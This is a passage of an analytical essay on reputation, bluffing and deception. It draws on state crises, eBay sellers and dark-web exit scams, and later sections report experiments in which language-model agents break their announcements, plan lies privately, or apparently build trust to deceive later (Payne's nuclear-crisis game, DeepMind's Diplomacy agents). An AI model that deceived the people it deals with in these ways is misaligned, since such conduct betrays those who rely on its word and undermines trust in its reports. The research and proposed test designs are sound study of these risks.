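Some countries get into many disputes, which gives them more chances both to yield and to be challenged. The second row adjusts for this, which weakens the effect but does not remove it. The effect also remained when Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo compared each pair of countries only with itself at other times. The evidence for a benefit from winning is weaker, since the benefit appears only when the analysis adjusts for the number of recent disputes.

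These results don't show that a state caught bluffing is believed less, because a state counts as having yielded whether it threatened war and then backed down or conceded without making any threat. In Sartori's theory, backing down after a threat damages a state's reputation for honesty, while conceding without one protects it. Both theories could be right, since a state that honestly concedes small issues might face more challenges but be believed more readily when it does threaten.

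The effect also depended on the subject of the earlier dispute. Yielding over something other than territory had a much smaller and statistically insignificant effect on later territorial challenges. Part of the fifteenfold increase after yielding over territory may come from the same quarrel continuing, but the difference is consistent with the argument that a record on one subject is weak evidence about another.

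A country may also yield because of a weakness that would invite further challenges anyway. A government close to collapse may give way this year and face new demands next year, even if nobody considers its past behavior. Comparing the same pair of countries over time controls for lasting differences between pairs, but not for a sudden weakness like this.

### What leaders discuss in a crisis

Daryl Press studied what leaders said to one another and came to nearly the opposite conclusion. According to Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo, he examined European politics in the 1930s and American decisions during the Cold War, and found no evidence that Nazi leaders or American policymakers predicted an opponent's behaviour from its record of backing down. He argued that they instead judged whether the opponent had the power to carry out a threat and enough interest in the issue to do so.

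Ted Hopf, another critic of reputation, found that Soviet leaders did not use American conduct in peripheral regions to predict American conduct in Europe or East Asia. Jonathan Mercer, also a critic, argued that leaders attribute an opponent's retreat to circumstances but its firmness to character. If so, a state can gain a reputation among its adversaries for resolve but not for weakness.

Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo object that interests and past conduct are not competing explanations. When a government backs down, its rivals revise their estimate of its interests, because backing down suggests that it cares little about the issue or expects to lose a lot by fighting. They may later cite the new estimate without mentioning the event behind it. A historian reading the minutes would then find a discussion of interests, even though past conduct had shaped it. Press allowed for this possibility,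 but Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think he paid it too little attention.

They also think critics have looked for evidence at the wrong time. Once a crisis begins, leaders concentrate on new information, such as troop movements and negotiations. A state's past conduct matters more when a rival is deciding whether to start a dispute. Before Argentina invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982, its foreign minister, Nicanor Costa Méndez, reasoned that Britain had made deals instead of using force ever since the Suez crisis of 1956, most recently over Rhodesia. After the invasion, the Argentines still said that Britain didn't value the islands enough to fight, but they no longer talked about its past conduct.

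Costa Méndez was wrong, and Britain fought. The example shows a government using a record, but not that the record deserved much weight. The junta also had domestic reasons for invading, although Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo think it probably would not have invaded if it had not underestimated Britain.

The two sides disagree less than they first appear to. War on the Rocks' *What American Credibility Myth?*, which presents Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo's argument to a wider audience, adds that governments that make concessions to separatists are more likely to face further challenges. A critic replying there agreed that America's past behaviour probably influences its adversaries, but rejected the stronger claim that the United States must intervene in one country to be able to coerce another.

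Press's finding still matters to a receiver judging a commitment claim. When leaders have to decide, they seem to look mostly for evidence about the present dispute. That is sensible if the sender's record is long but concerns smaller matters, though it is a mistake if the record contains the only evidence that the sender makes false claims and nobody mentions it.

### Why called bluffs are an unusual sample

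Any study of past threats has to account for rivals choosing which ones to test. Suppose a group of trusted states and a group of distrusted states each bluff 100 times. If rivals resist 10 percent of the trusted states' bluffs and 50 percent of the distrusted states' bluffs, historians will find 10 called bluffs in the first group and 50 in the second. They might conclude that distrusted states bluff five times as often, although both groups bluff equally often.

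The same selection makes it hard to measure what a state loses by being caught bluffing. Rivals are most likely to call a bluff when they already doubt the state. If they also disbelieve its next threat, the exposure may have reduced its credibility, or they may still doubt it for the same reasons as before. A researcher would have to compare that state with an equally doubted one whose bluff succeeded, but a successful bluff usually looks like a sincere threat.

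Fearon (2002), in *Selection Effects and Deterrence*, explains how selection can make even credible threats look useless. Suppose 100 rivals might challenge a state, and 80 care only a little about the issue while 20 are determined. If the state has a poor record of carrying out its threats, all 100 start a dispute. If the 80 then back down when it threatens war, 80 percent of its threats succeed. If the state has an excellent record, the 80 never start a dispute. The other 20 have already taken its record into account and don't back down, so none of its threats succeed.

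A researcher who studied only the disputes would conclude that a good record is harmful, although it prevented 80 disputes out of 100. Fearon uses this reasoning to reinterpret a disagreement over earlier data on deterrence. Richard Ned Lebow and Janice Gross Stein had removed cases whose threats were not very credible, because they thought the theory applied only to credible threats. If rivals select themselves in this way, removing those cases should increase the failure rate among the rest.

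This is one reason to study whether disputes begin, as Weisiger and Yarhi-Milo did, and not only how they end. But even then, researchers can't identify successful bluffs.

### eBay sellers before they leave

Online buyers usually find out whether a seller was honest, because they either receive what they paid for or don't. Their ratings then become part of the seller's public record. In *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, Cabral and Hortaçsu used eBay data to follow sellers' ratings over time.

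In their model, a seller's first negative rating lowers its reputation and its effort. Sales and prices fall, and further negative ratings arrive faster. Sellers with worse records are also more likely to leave, perhaps to return under another name. The data were broadly consistent with these predictions.

In the version published in 2010, a seller's sales grew by about 5 percent a week before the first negative rating and shrank by about 8 percent a week after it. Later negative ratings arrived about 25 percent faster than the first and did less damage. Just before leaving, sellers received more negative ratings than their lifetime average.

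That last result would be expected if dishonest sellers built up a good record, took payment for a final batch of orders, sent nothing and disappeared. But a seller who loses interest, runs short of money or falls ill may also post parcels late, collect complaints and close the shop. In Cabral and Hortaçsu's model, one bad rating can also start the decline, because a seller with a damaged reputation has less to gain from protecting it.

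The order of events would help distinguish these explanations. A seller who planned to cash in would want as many large orders as possible at the end, so sales should rise while the record is still clean, and complaints should follow in a burst. A seller in decline would receive the first complaints earlier, and sales would fall before the exit. The sharp fall in sales after a first negative rating and the higher exit rate of sellers with poor records fit decline better. Some sellers may still have planned their exits, since a small group may not show up in averages.

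Some eBay users also build a record before they sell much. They can earn favourable ratings as buyers just by paying promptly for cheap items. Such a rating reveals little about whether the user will later deliver an expensive camera, but building a record this way need not be a sign of planned fraud. In the earlier version of their paper, Cabral and Hortaçsu argue that better sellers gain more from building a reputation this way because they expect to use it for longer.

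Exit scams are clearer examples of giving up a reputation for a one-time gain. In March 2015 the operators of Evolution, an illegal market on the dark web, disappeared with bitcoin reportedly worth about $12 million. The market had held customers' payments until their orders arrived, to protect them from dishonest sellers, so the operators could steal more as more people trusted them with money.

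Even a theft like this doesn't prove that the operators planned it from the start. Suppose a market's operator earns $50,000 a week and values each week's income at 99 percent of the previous week's, so that future income is worth about $5 million today. An operator who cares only about money will run the market honestly while it holds $2 million of customers' funds, but will steal the funds once they exceed $5 million. Customers would see the same long clean record and sudden loss if the operator had planned the theft from the first day. To protect themselves, customers would have to watch how much the operator could take at once.

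### The lies missing from the data

Successful deceptions can stay secret for decades. Pujol told his story publicly in 1985, and MI5 released the files on his case in 1999. A researcher who used only German records from the war would have classified him as one of Germany's best agents and cited his German medal as evidence.

Suppose that 100 senders with clean records reach a decisive moment, 20 of them lie, and a quarter of those lies later become known. Observers would count five liars and 95 honest senders. Famous cases can instead make lying look more common than it is, because historians write more about a spy who deceived Hitler than about one who truthfully reported a minor troop movement. A researcher can't use these cases to estimate how likely a sender is to lie without knowing how many lies stayed hidden and how many honest senders nobody wrote about.

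The computer in the Paris laboratory recorded every lie, so the share of senders who exploited their reputation by lying can be measured directly. No comparable figure exists for spies or governments. eBay data come closer, since buyers usually find out what they have received, but their ratings don't show when a seller decided to stop sending the goods.

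## Experiments with language-model agents that announce and then act

In several recent experiments, agents run by language models announced an action in a game and were then free to choose a different one. Experimenters can ask such an agent to write down, before each move, whether it means to do what it announced, which nobody can ask of an eBay seller before each sale.

### A single announcement

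*Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (Shi, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine models in six one-round games. In one game, diners split a restaurant bill equally, so each has a motive to order the expensive dish and let the others pay for most of it. In another, fishers share a lake that collapses if their total catch is too large. The prompt gave the rules, the model's supposed announcement and the other players' announcements, then asked the model what it would actually do. On average, the models broke 56.6 percent of the announcements, with rates from 29 percent for Alibaba's Qwen3-30B to 68 percent for Google's Gemini 3 Flash.

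Many of these breaches harmed nobody. Shi and colleagues assigned the announcements instead of letting the models choose them, and covered every combination so that all the models faced the same incentives to break them. In some combinations, a player who breaks its word helps everyone. For example, if three fishers announce catches of 4, 3 and 3, and the lake collapses when the total exceeds 9, the first fisher saves everyone's catch by taking 3 instead of 4. The models broke their word 73 percent of the time when they could gain from it without harming the group, and 38 percent of the time when the gain came at the group's expense.

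The prompt also told each model to maximize its own outcome, and there was no later round in which anyone could respond to a lie. A selfish player in that position would ignore its own announcement. The 56.6 percent figure is therefore a baseline for agents that face no consequences for lying.

Shi and colleagues also had another model, GPT-5.1, read the explanations that accompanied 20,428 broken announcements. For most of the nine models, the majority of explanations showed little or no awareness of breaking a promise, and many never mentioned the announcement. Searching these explanations for a stated intention to deceive would have missed most of the breaches. But the prompt asked only for brief reasoning, so a model may have taken the announcement into account without mentioning it.

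### Five agents and ten rounds

Shi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) ran a companion experiment, *When Agents Lie*, in which the agents made their own announcements and had a record to protect. Each group of five played one of the same six games for ten rounds. In each round, every agent first wrote a private plan of what it would do and say. The agents then made their announcements in turn, each seeing the earlier ones, and finally chose their actions in private.

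After the round, all the agents saw the announcements, actions and payoffs. Each agent gave every other agent a trust score from 1 to 5, with a sentence or two of assessment. The software added these scores and assessments to that agent's planning prompt for the next round.

The agents used OpenAI's GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 or Meta's Llama 4 Maverick. All five agents used the same model in 18 of the 126 conditions, and one or two used a different model from the rest in the other 108. Each condition had 20 repetitions, for about 126,000 decisions in total.

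The table shows the percentage of announcements that agents broke in the single-model groups. The figure in brackets is the percentage of those breaches that already appeared in the private plan.

| Game | GPT-5.2 | Claude Opus 4.6 | Llama 4 Maverick |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared restaurant bill | 97 (100) | 27 (98) | 98 (100) |
| Bar that is fun only if under half attend | 49 (32) | 37 (74) | 99 (100) |
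| Fishing lake | 74 (54) | 54 (89) | 10 (28) |
| Unpaid task that someone must volunteer for | 29 (4) | 62 (44) | 66 (87) |
| Contributions to a shared pool | 26 (92) | 20 (92) | 88 (95) |
| Reward set by the least hard-working member | 15 (76) | 0 | 25 (75) |

Across the whole table, agents broke 49 percent of their announcements and had planned about four in five of the breaches. The planning prompt may have encouraged this, since it had agents state separately what they would do and what they would say. Shi and colleagues also warn that a written plan may not reflect the process that produces the choice.

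Depending on the game, Claude broke 0 to 62 percent of its announcements, GPT-5.2 broke 15 to 97 percent and Llama broke 10 to 99 percent. A model's record in one game would therefore have been a poor guide to its honesty in another. Claude kept all 1,000 of its announcements in the last game, but an opportunistic sender would have done the same, because once the others put in full effort, an agent that does less only lowers its own payoff.

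Some of the broken announcements were harmless or even pointless. In the restaurant game, the Llama agents announced that they would order the expensive dish and then ordered the cheap one. They earned $2.99 each on average, almost the $3 that diners get when everyone orders the cheap dish. The GPT-5.2 agents did the reverse, which left them with $2 each. In the bar game, the Llama agents repeatedly announced that they would go and then stayed home. They earned almost nothing, although a single guest in the empty bar would have earned $10.

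In the volunteering game, false promises hurt everyone because each player loses $5 if nobody volunteers. In the first round, 98 percent of the Llama agents and 60 percent of the Claude agents promised to volunteer, and none of them did. They may have relied on one another's promises while planning to break their own.

### Learning to be honest about defecting

Shi and colleagues found four patterns over the ten rounds. In some groups, the share of broken announcements stayed high. In others, it dropped quickly, declined gradually or rose. These examples show all four:

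| Model and game | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 5 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, restaurant bill | 90% | 97% | 100% | 92% |
| Claude, restaurant bill | 100% | 6% | 22% | 21% |
| GPT-5.2, shared pool | 97% | 62% | 11% | 5% |
| Claude, fishing lake | 95% | 76% | 48% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2, volunteering | 10% | 19% | 36% | 33% |

Although the rates fell, the payoffs suggest that concern for their records mostly did not make the agents behave better. Claude's rate in the restaurant game dropped from 100 percent to 6 percent because the agents stopped promising to order the cheap dish. They kept ordering the expensive one, so the payoff stayed at about $2.

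GPT-5.2 did much the same in the shared-pool game, where each player can keep five tokens or contribute some of them. By the ninth round, it broke only 1 percent of its announcements, but it earned exactly what players get when nobody contributes. Claude became more cooperative in this game. Its average payoff in the last round implies that agents were contributing about two of their five tokens.

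Claude and GPT-5.2 also learned to defect honestly when they played the restaurant game together. In the first round, about 90 percent of their announcements were false promises to order cheap. By the fourth round, Shi and colleagues report, both models were truthfully announcing the expensive dish, and trust scores had risen from about 1.3 to about 4. Everyone still earned $2. (Some mixed groups changed less. When one Claude agent announced before four GPT-5.2 agents, the latter had an average deception rate of 66 percent over the ten rounds.)

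Once nobody believes a promise to order cheap, an agent has nothing to gain by making one instead of telling the truth. The trust scores were accurate in that these agents did what they announced. But a high score didn't mean that an agent would cooperate, or that it would stay truthful if lying became profitable. The firms in Fudenberg and colleagues' bad equilibrium also kept all their promises, but they promised very little effort.

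None of the four patterns shows agents telling the truth for several rounds to build trust and then exploiting that trust with a lie. Every round had the same stake, and the prompts didn't say how many rounds there would be, so agents had no reason to save a lie for a particular round. The averages could also hide this behavior if agents lied in different rounds.

### Misplaced trust in mixed groups

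In the restaurant game, some models did much better than others when they played together. These are the average payoffs when the lone agent announced first:

| Group | Lone agent | Each of the other four |
|---|---|---|
| Llama among GPT-5.2 agents | $0.82 | $2.37 |
| Llama among Claude agents | $0.02 | $2.62 |
| GPT-5.2 among Llama agents | $4.15 | $2.60 |
| Claude among Llama agents | $5.99 | $1.95 |

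Shi and colleagues think the differences arise because Llama treats an announcement as a commitment, whereas GPT-5.2 and Claude treat it as cheap talk. When the others promise to order cheap meals, Llama orders a cheap meal and ends up paying for their expensive ones. The gap appeared in the first round and lasted through the tenth. The lone Llama agent lost more when it announced last, after hearing everyone else.

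Misplaced trust can't be the whole explanation. An agent that orders the cheap dish while the other four order the expensive one loses $3.80 and saves each of them $1.20. The payoffs therefore imply that Llama ordered the cheap dish in about half the rounds with Claude, while the Claude agents almost always ordered the expensive one. But the Claude agents' deception rate in these groups was only 14 percent, so they had usually announced that they would order the expensive dish.

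The GPT-5.2 agents were less honest, with a deception rate of 79 percent. The Llama agents gave them average trust scores below 2, where 2 means "probably untrustworthy", but still ordered the cheap dish in about three rounds out of ten. They also ordered it in all-Llama groups, even though everyone had announced the expensive dish, so they may tend to order the cheap dish whatever the others announce. In groups of two Llama agents and three GPT-5.2 agents, the Llama agents earned more, at $4.38 against $1.53.

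In the bar game, a receiver can profit from senders' record of false announcements. A sender that always lies about a choice between two actions reveals as much information as one that always tells the truth. The Llama agents almost always said they would go to the bar and then stayed away, so a lone Claude agent among four of them could have the bar to itself. Claude earned $7.40 per round, and $8.55 when it announced last.

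### Showing agents one another's records

Bhandary, Carucci and colleagues (2026), in *Is Lying an Emergent Behaviour in LLMs?*, tested what happens when agents can see how honest their neighbours have been. Twenty agents, all run by OpenAI's GPT-5-mini, built up industry and armies and could attack their neighbours for resources. They also used up a shared biosphere, and everyone lost if it ran out. Each turn, an agent could declare whether it would attack on the next turn, and whom. In some simulations, the prompt summarised how consistently each neighbour had done what it declared.

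| Outcome | Without records | With records |
|---|---|---|
| Simulations ending in extinction | 13% | 0% |
| Biosphere left, no permission to lie | 40% | 54% |
| Biosphere left, explicit permission to lie | 46% | 61% |
| Agents surviving, no permission to lie | 26% | 32% |
| Agents surviving, explicit permission to lie | 40% | 47% |

The records improved these outcomes but had little effect on the overall rate of false declarations, which was 44 percent without permission to lie and 65 percent with it. The number of attacks hardly changed either. Agents became less likely to promise peace and then attack, but these betrayals never made up more than about 2 percent of declarations. The agents may have become better at judging which declarations to believe, though the experiment doesn't show how the records helped.

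Some of the false declarations may not have been lies. Agents declared their plans a turn in advance, and by the next turn a planned attack might no longer have made sense. A receiver who counted every change of plan as a lie would have underestimated how honest its neighbours were.

*Knowledge-Verified Emergent Deception in LLM Agents Under Conflicting Incentives* (2026) examines a different effect of reputation by giving customers low, medium or high initial trust in the agent they deal with. Eleven models lied often enough to compare. Without instructions to lie, they lied in about 38 percent of the relevant rounds at every level of trust, but the share of lies that succeeded rose from about 18 percent at low trust to 58 percent at high trust.

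Customers who started out more trusting lost more trust afterwards, but the agents didn't lie more often to the customers who were easiest to deceive. The agents hadn't earned the customers' initial trust, so the experiment can't show whether they would build a reputation in order to exploit it.

### Why steadiness is not honesty

An agent can behave predictably without keeping its word. In *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents*, Lorè, Zhu and Heydari (2026) used four small open-weight models and had pairs of agents play ten rounds of games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt. Some pairs exchanged one-sentence messages before each round. Agents switched actions between rounds 63.8 percent of the time without messages and 18.9 percent of the time with them.

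This measure records only whether an agent repeated its previous action. An agent that promised to cooperate before every round and always defected would count as perfectly steady, while one that changed its action every round and truthfully announced each change would count as completely unsteady. Lorè and colleagues didn't compare the messages with the actions, so a receiver can't use their result to decide whether to believe the messages.

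Part of the effect didn't depend on the messages' content. In a follow-up, Lorè and colleagues took decisions from the games and changed only the latest message. For the model Qwen 2.5, the partner's real message reduced expected switching by 12.9 percentage points compared with no message, and irrelevant text reduced it by 7.4. For Falcon 3, irrelevant text worked about as well as the real message.

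Two of the models, Qwen 2.5 and Granite 3.3, account for most of the average reduction in switching. Without messages, they changed their action more than 90 percent of the time, and messages mostly stopped this. The other two models were steadier without messages, and their switching fell by only 14.5 and 8.3 points. Messages made play steadier in 71 of the 96 combinations of model, game and setting, and less steady in five. Agents also cooperated more and earned more on average with messages, though whether the messages were truthful remains unknown.

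### Diplomacy agents that waited to break an agreement

An earlier experiment with a different kind of AI came closer to showing agents exploit a reputation for honesty. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) at DeepMind built agents for Diplomacy, a board game in which seven players compete for territory on a map of Europe. Players negotiate before each turn and then all move at once, and nothing forces them to keep their agreements. The agents weren't language models. They learned the game from records of human play and then by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful moves, and they negotiated by proposing formal contracts for the next turn.

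Agents that always kept their contracts did badly against agents that broke them whenever this looked profitable. The more sophisticated contract-breakers won two to three times as often as the agents that kept them. Kramár and colleagues then built agents that punished a breach by choosing their moves for the rest of the game to reduce the offender's chance of winning as well as to improve their own. When most players punished breaches, frequent contract-breakers won less often than the punishers.

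The next agent learned when to break its contracts. Each turn, it estimated its immediate gain from a breach and the other players' ability to retaliate. It kept every contract until the gain was above one threshold and the ability to retaliate was below another. After that, it broke contracts whenever this looked profitable. Kramár and colleagues chose the thresholds with which the agent won most often against six punishing agents.

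With the best thresholds, the agent kept 99.8 percent of its peace agreements. In games where it broke one, it did so in turn 82 on average, and the games averaged 101 turns. It won 53 percent of those games, though it had waited for a favourable position before breaking the agreement. Over all games, it won only 1.7 percent more often than the punishing agents. In a version with contracts that specified exact moves, it kept 99.7 percent of the contracts and won 1.0 percent more often.

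This agent behaved much like an opportunistic sender with a clean record. A receiver who looked only at the 99.8 percent figure would have had no warning of the breach, which came when breaching was most profitable and least risky. But the punishing agents treated every player as honest until its first breach instead of trying to infer its type, so the experiment tested the fear of punishment, not how receivers judge a record. Sobel's receiver, by contrast, would have become more doubtful as a breach became more profitable.

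Punishing also lowered the punishers' own payoffs when many players broke their contracts, so an agent that kept learning might stop punishing. Kramár and colleagues found that a population of punishing agents was close to equilibrium but not fully stable. A company that tries to deter bluffing by resisting a fixed share of claims has a similar problem, because it does better by conceding each claim than by resisting it.

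### A deadline in a simulated nuclear crisis

Of the experiments with language models, *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) comes closest to testing a decisive moment. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games. In each turn, both sides publicly signalled what they would do and privately chose an action, from surrender to full nuclear war. Twelve of the games had a deadline.

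At low levels of escalation, Claude's actions matched its signals 84 percent of the time. Its actions were more aggressive than it had signalled 70 percent of the time at middle levels and 60 percent of the time at high levels. Payne concludes that Claude was building trust at low stakes so that it could deceive its opponents later.

That would closely match Sobel's prediction, but the figures may instead reflect Payne's choice to group the turns by how aggressive the action turned out to be. Even if Claude's signals were only rough guesses about what it would do, its most aggressive actions would tend to exceed them. Claude also helped decide when the crisis escalated, so the experiment didn't compare its honesty across stakes that someone else had set.

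GPT-5.2 changed much more under a deadline. It lost all four of its open-ended games against other models but won six of eight with deadlines. In one of these, it showed restraint for 18 turns, often threatening stronger action than it took. In turn 19, it chose a large nuclear campaign, which the simulation's random accident rule then turned into full nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted that GPT-5.2 would use only conventional forces because it had so often failed to act on its threats.

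Payne describes this as GPT-5.2 exploiting its reputation. But the model's last signal was true, because it publicly signalled the same nuclear campaign that it chose. Gemini was misled by a record of empty threats, so GPT-5.2 was not using a reputation for honesty to deceive it. Gemini also could not have acted on the final signal, because both sides chose their signals and actions at the same time. Still, the episode shows the danger of dismissing a threat only because earlier ones were empty.

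In Ettinger and Jehiel's game, both sides know in advance when the decisive moment will come, and the receiver hears the sender's announcement before acting. None of these experiments combines those two features. The Diplomacy agent chose its own moment against opponents who never suspected it. Payne's deadlines came with different scenarios, so he couldn't fully separate their effect from that of the rest of the story. The language-model experiments used models that were no longer the newest by the end of 2026.

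### How to test Sobel's prediction

The two-period version of Sobel's game would be a simple test. Half of the senders would be programs that always told the truth, and the other half would be language models rewarded for misleading the receiver. The receivers, also language models, would know this and would estimate the probability that each announcement was false. The second period would count as much as the first for some pairs, and five or twenty times as much for others.

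In theory, 68 percent of the opposed senders lie in the first period when the two periods have equal stakes, but only 15 percent do when the second period counts twenty times as much. A true first announcement should make receivers less doubtful when the stakes are equal and much more doubtful when they are unequal. A receiver that judged senders only by how often they had told the truth would become less doubtful in both cases.

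The experimenter should tell some senders about the larger stake only after their first announcement. If a model is truthful in the first period only when told that a larger stake is coming, it is probably building trust to exploit later. If it is equally truthful either way, its honesty needs another explanation. Before the first announcement, the experimenter could also ask the model for a private plan covering both periods, to see whether it already planned the later lie.

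The experimenter could test the receivers separately by replacing the language-model senders with programs that lie exactly as often as the theory predicts. Otherwise, a receiver might look too trusting when the senders it met were unusually honest. The experimenter should also vary the prompts, because a model told only to maximize its payoff may behave differently from one given ordinary business instructions.

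The theory predicts that 37 percent of opposed senders will lie immediately when the second period counts five times as much as the first. About 60 opposed senders at each stake would usually be enough to distinguish that rate from 15 percent. Shi and colleagues paid about $1,700 for roughly half a million model calls, so a much larger experiment would be affordable. But 60 runs of one model would mainly show how that model responds to one prompt. Learning about AI agents more generally would require repeating the test with many models and prompts.

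The same design could test a commitment claim. In the last period, the software could bind 30 percent of the honest senders to go ahead with a strike, as in the union example. Every sender could then claim to be bound, and the receiver would decide whether to yield. The experimenter would know which senders were bound even when the receiver yielded, and could count the successful bluffs that are missing from historical records.

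## Records of agents that can be copied, renamed or retrained

Most models of reputation assume one lasting sender whose type never changes. An experimenter can keep the same sender in every period, but a company that runs a language-model agent can rename it, change the model behind the old name, or run thousands of copies at once. A clean record is worth less, or sometimes more, when the assumption fails.

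### New names

*The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms* (Friedman and Resnick, 2001) studies communities whose members can change their names for free, as on many websites. It cites a press report about a woman who pretended to have an eating disorder in an online support group. When the group found out, she joined other groups and told new stories.

In their model, players from a large population meet in random pairs and play a prisoner's dilemma. If both cooperate, each gets 1. If only one cooperates, that player loses 1 and the other gets 2. If neither cooperates, both get 0. After each period, some players leave and newcomers replace them. Everyone can look up what each name has done, but a player who takes a new name looks exactly like a newcomer.

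If names were permanent, players could cooperate with everyone except those who had cheated in the previous period, and almost nobody would cheat. If new names are free, a player can cheat, gain 1, and return under a new name to be treated well again. If the players tried to deter this by threatening to end all cooperation after a single offence by anyone, cooperation would soon collapse in a large population, because somebody cheats by mistake in almost every period.

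In Friedman and Resnick's solution, newcomers must "pay their dues" by cooperating with established players, who sometimes cheat them. If a tenth of the players leave each period, the average stay is ten periods and, by their formula, established players must cheat newcomers about 58 percent of the time. A newcomer expects to earn slightly less than 0 in the first period instead of 1, and later recovers half of that loss by cheating other newcomers. The net loss is about 0.53 out of a possible 10, or 5 percent. If a quarter of the players left each period, the net loss would be 14 percent, so the burden would be heaviest on agents that exist only for short tasks.

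Honest newcomers bear this loss too. Friedman and Resnick prove that no other equilibrium does much better in a large population where people make occasional mistakes. An established name has to be worth enough that its owner won't cheat and start again under a new name. Transferring something from newcomers to established players achieves this with the least waste. Letting newcomers begin with small stakes wastes more, because nobody receives what the newcomers give up.

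Nobody in this model has a hidden type, so the distrust is only a convention. *Reputation-driven industry dynamics* (Vial and Zurita, 2013) describes a market where a new name is itself evidence against a firm. Firms that have done poorly leave, and some return under another name, so in the long run newcomers have the lowest reputation of any active firm. Suppose that 60 of every 100 new names belong to exposed opportunists and the other 40 to true newcomers, of whom 20 percent are opportunistic. The probability that a new name belongs to an opportunist is then 68 percent, and an honest agent with a new name starts under that suspicion.

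An entry fee would discourage renaming, but a fee high enough to deter rich players can exclude poor ones. In an example from Friedman and Resnick, rich players care a hundredth as much about money as poor players do. The fee must be above 100 to stop the rich from cheating, but a lifetime of cooperation is worth only about 10 to a poor player. Similarly, a fee that deterred a large company from discarding its agents' names could keep out small companies.

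In "The Social Cost of Cheap Pseudonyms", Friedman and Resnick prefer an intermediary that gives each person only one permanent identifier per community. The intermediary can use a cryptographic technique called a blind signature to certify the identifier without learning which one the person uses. People may still use ordinary names, but others will distrust those who do, so honest people choose the permanent identifier. For AI agents, the limit would have to apply to the person or company in charge, since anyone with access to a program can copy it.

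A sender could also keep its name and erase the bad entries from its record. *Reputation Effects with Endogenous Records* shows that if erasing is cheap enough and no seller is honest, every seller supplies poor quality in every period, even if sellers differ in their profits and erasing costs.

### The same name after an update

An update creates the opposite problem, because the agent changes but keeps its record. Economists have studied this problem in firms or governments that may change hands without anyone noticing.

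If a sender's type can change, old evidence gradually loses its value. Suppose a receiver is certain today that a sender is honest. In each later period, a new sender has a 2 percent chance of secretly taking over the name, and 20 percent of new senders are opportunistic. If opportunists would also tell the truth in ordinary announcements, the receiver can't use those announcements to tell the types apart. The receiver's estimate of the probability that the sender is opportunistic then rises to about 4 percent after ten periods and 13 percent after fifty, even though the record stays perfect.

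An old lie loses value as evidence in the same way. *Public Trust and Government Betrayal* (Phelan 2001) models governments that betray the public erratically and regain its trust only gradually. The same reasoning applies to Mailath's firm and its customers. Suppose the firm has a 5 percent chance of changing hands each period, and half of new owners always work hard. After the firm slacks, customers put the chance that the present owner is honest at 2.5 percent. Successive periods of hard work raise that to 7, 16, 33 and 66 percent. Until it reaches 66 percent, an opportunistic owner slacks just often enough that customers expect good work half the time. At 66 percent, an opportunistic owner slacks for certain. If the firm works hard even then, its owner must be honest, but the chance that the next period's owner is honest is only 97.5 percent.

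Hidden changes can also help receivers. *Who Wants a Good Reputation?* (Mailath and Samuelson, 2001) models competent firms that work hard to distinguish themselves from inept ones. If customers became almost certain that a firm was competent, one bad result would hardly change their minds, and the firm could put in less effort. When an inept owner may have taken over, a bad result still damages the firm's reputation, so the firm has a reason to keep working hard.

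If receivers can see when an agent changes, they need to discount its record only then. Suppose a long record has lowered suspicion of an agent to 2 percent, and 20 percent of newly released agents are opportunistic. If an update has a one in ten chance of making the agent as unpredictable as a new one, suspicion rises to 3.8 percent. If the chance is one in two, it rises to 11 percent. Outsiders will seldom know which chance is closer to the truth, because that depends on how the developer trained the new version.

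An operator can change an agent's behaviour without retraining it by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions given to the model. In simulations by Bhandary and colleagues, agents made more false declarations when they had explicit permission to lie. A record of truthfulness therefore applies to a model together with its instructions, which the operator can rewrite just before a decisive announcement.

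Receivers can also replace the sender. *Replacement and Reputation* (Kartik, Lipnowski and Pei, 2025) models voters who see a politician's results and decide whether to keep him. Some politicians always work hard, while opportunists would rather shirk but want to stay in office. If voters can discipline opportunists effectively, there are equilibria in which voters sometimes dismiss a politician who is more likely than a newcomer to be the hard-working type.

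Switching from a sender with a good reputation to a newcomer can be sensible if an opportunist with that reputation is about to exploit it. Suppose the present sender has a 30 percent chance of being an opportunist, and every opportunist with such a record would lie now. The chance of a lie is then 30 percent. If a newcomer has a 50 percent chance of being an opportunist, but opportunistic newcomers lie only 40 percent of the time, the chance that the newcomer lies is 20 percent, and the receiver should switch.

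Kartik and colleagues find that if voters cannot keep opportunists working in every period, every equilibrium eventually settles on a good politician. But in their model a dismissed politician never returns. If he could run again under a new name, voters would keep meeting opportunists they had already dismissed.

### One record for many copies

Suppose that 1,000 copies of an agent share a record, and that being believed in future is worth 9 to each of them. If the news of a lie destroys the whole reputation, the loss L is 9,000. If a lie gains g from each of N receivers before the news spreads, lying pays when N × g exceeds L:

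| Gain from each lie | Receivers the copies must deceive before the news spreads |
|---|---|
| 1 | 9,001 |
| 10 | 901 |
| 100 | 91 |
| 1,000 | 10 |
| 10,000 | 1 |

A single agent whose own record is worth 9 would lie for a gain of 10. If a thousand copies share a record, one copy that lies gains 10 but loses the group 9,000. Sharing a record therefore strongly deters isolated lies. It doesn't deter all the copies from lying at once, because together they would gain 10,000, which is more than the 9,000 they would lose.

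The deterrent works only if whoever controls a copy cares about the whole group. An operator who rents one copy for a single deal gains 10 from a lie and bears little of the loss, and an attacker who has hijacked a copy bears none of it.

Whether lying benefits the copies also depends on how fast the news spreads. If together they meet 1,000 receivers an hour and gain 10 from each lie, lying benefits them when the news takes more than 54 minutes to spread. False commitment claims are more dangerous because, as long as receivers yield, no news spreads and N keeps growing.

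A shared record also contains more evidence. Suppose an opportunist lies in 1 percent of ordinary periods. It has a 90 percent chance of making ten true announcements in a row, so such a run lowers a receiver's suspicion that the agent is an opportunist only from 20 percent to 18 percent. If 1,000 copies made ten announcements each, the shared record would contain about 100 lies, and receivers would hardly need to wait for the decisive moment to identify the opportunist.

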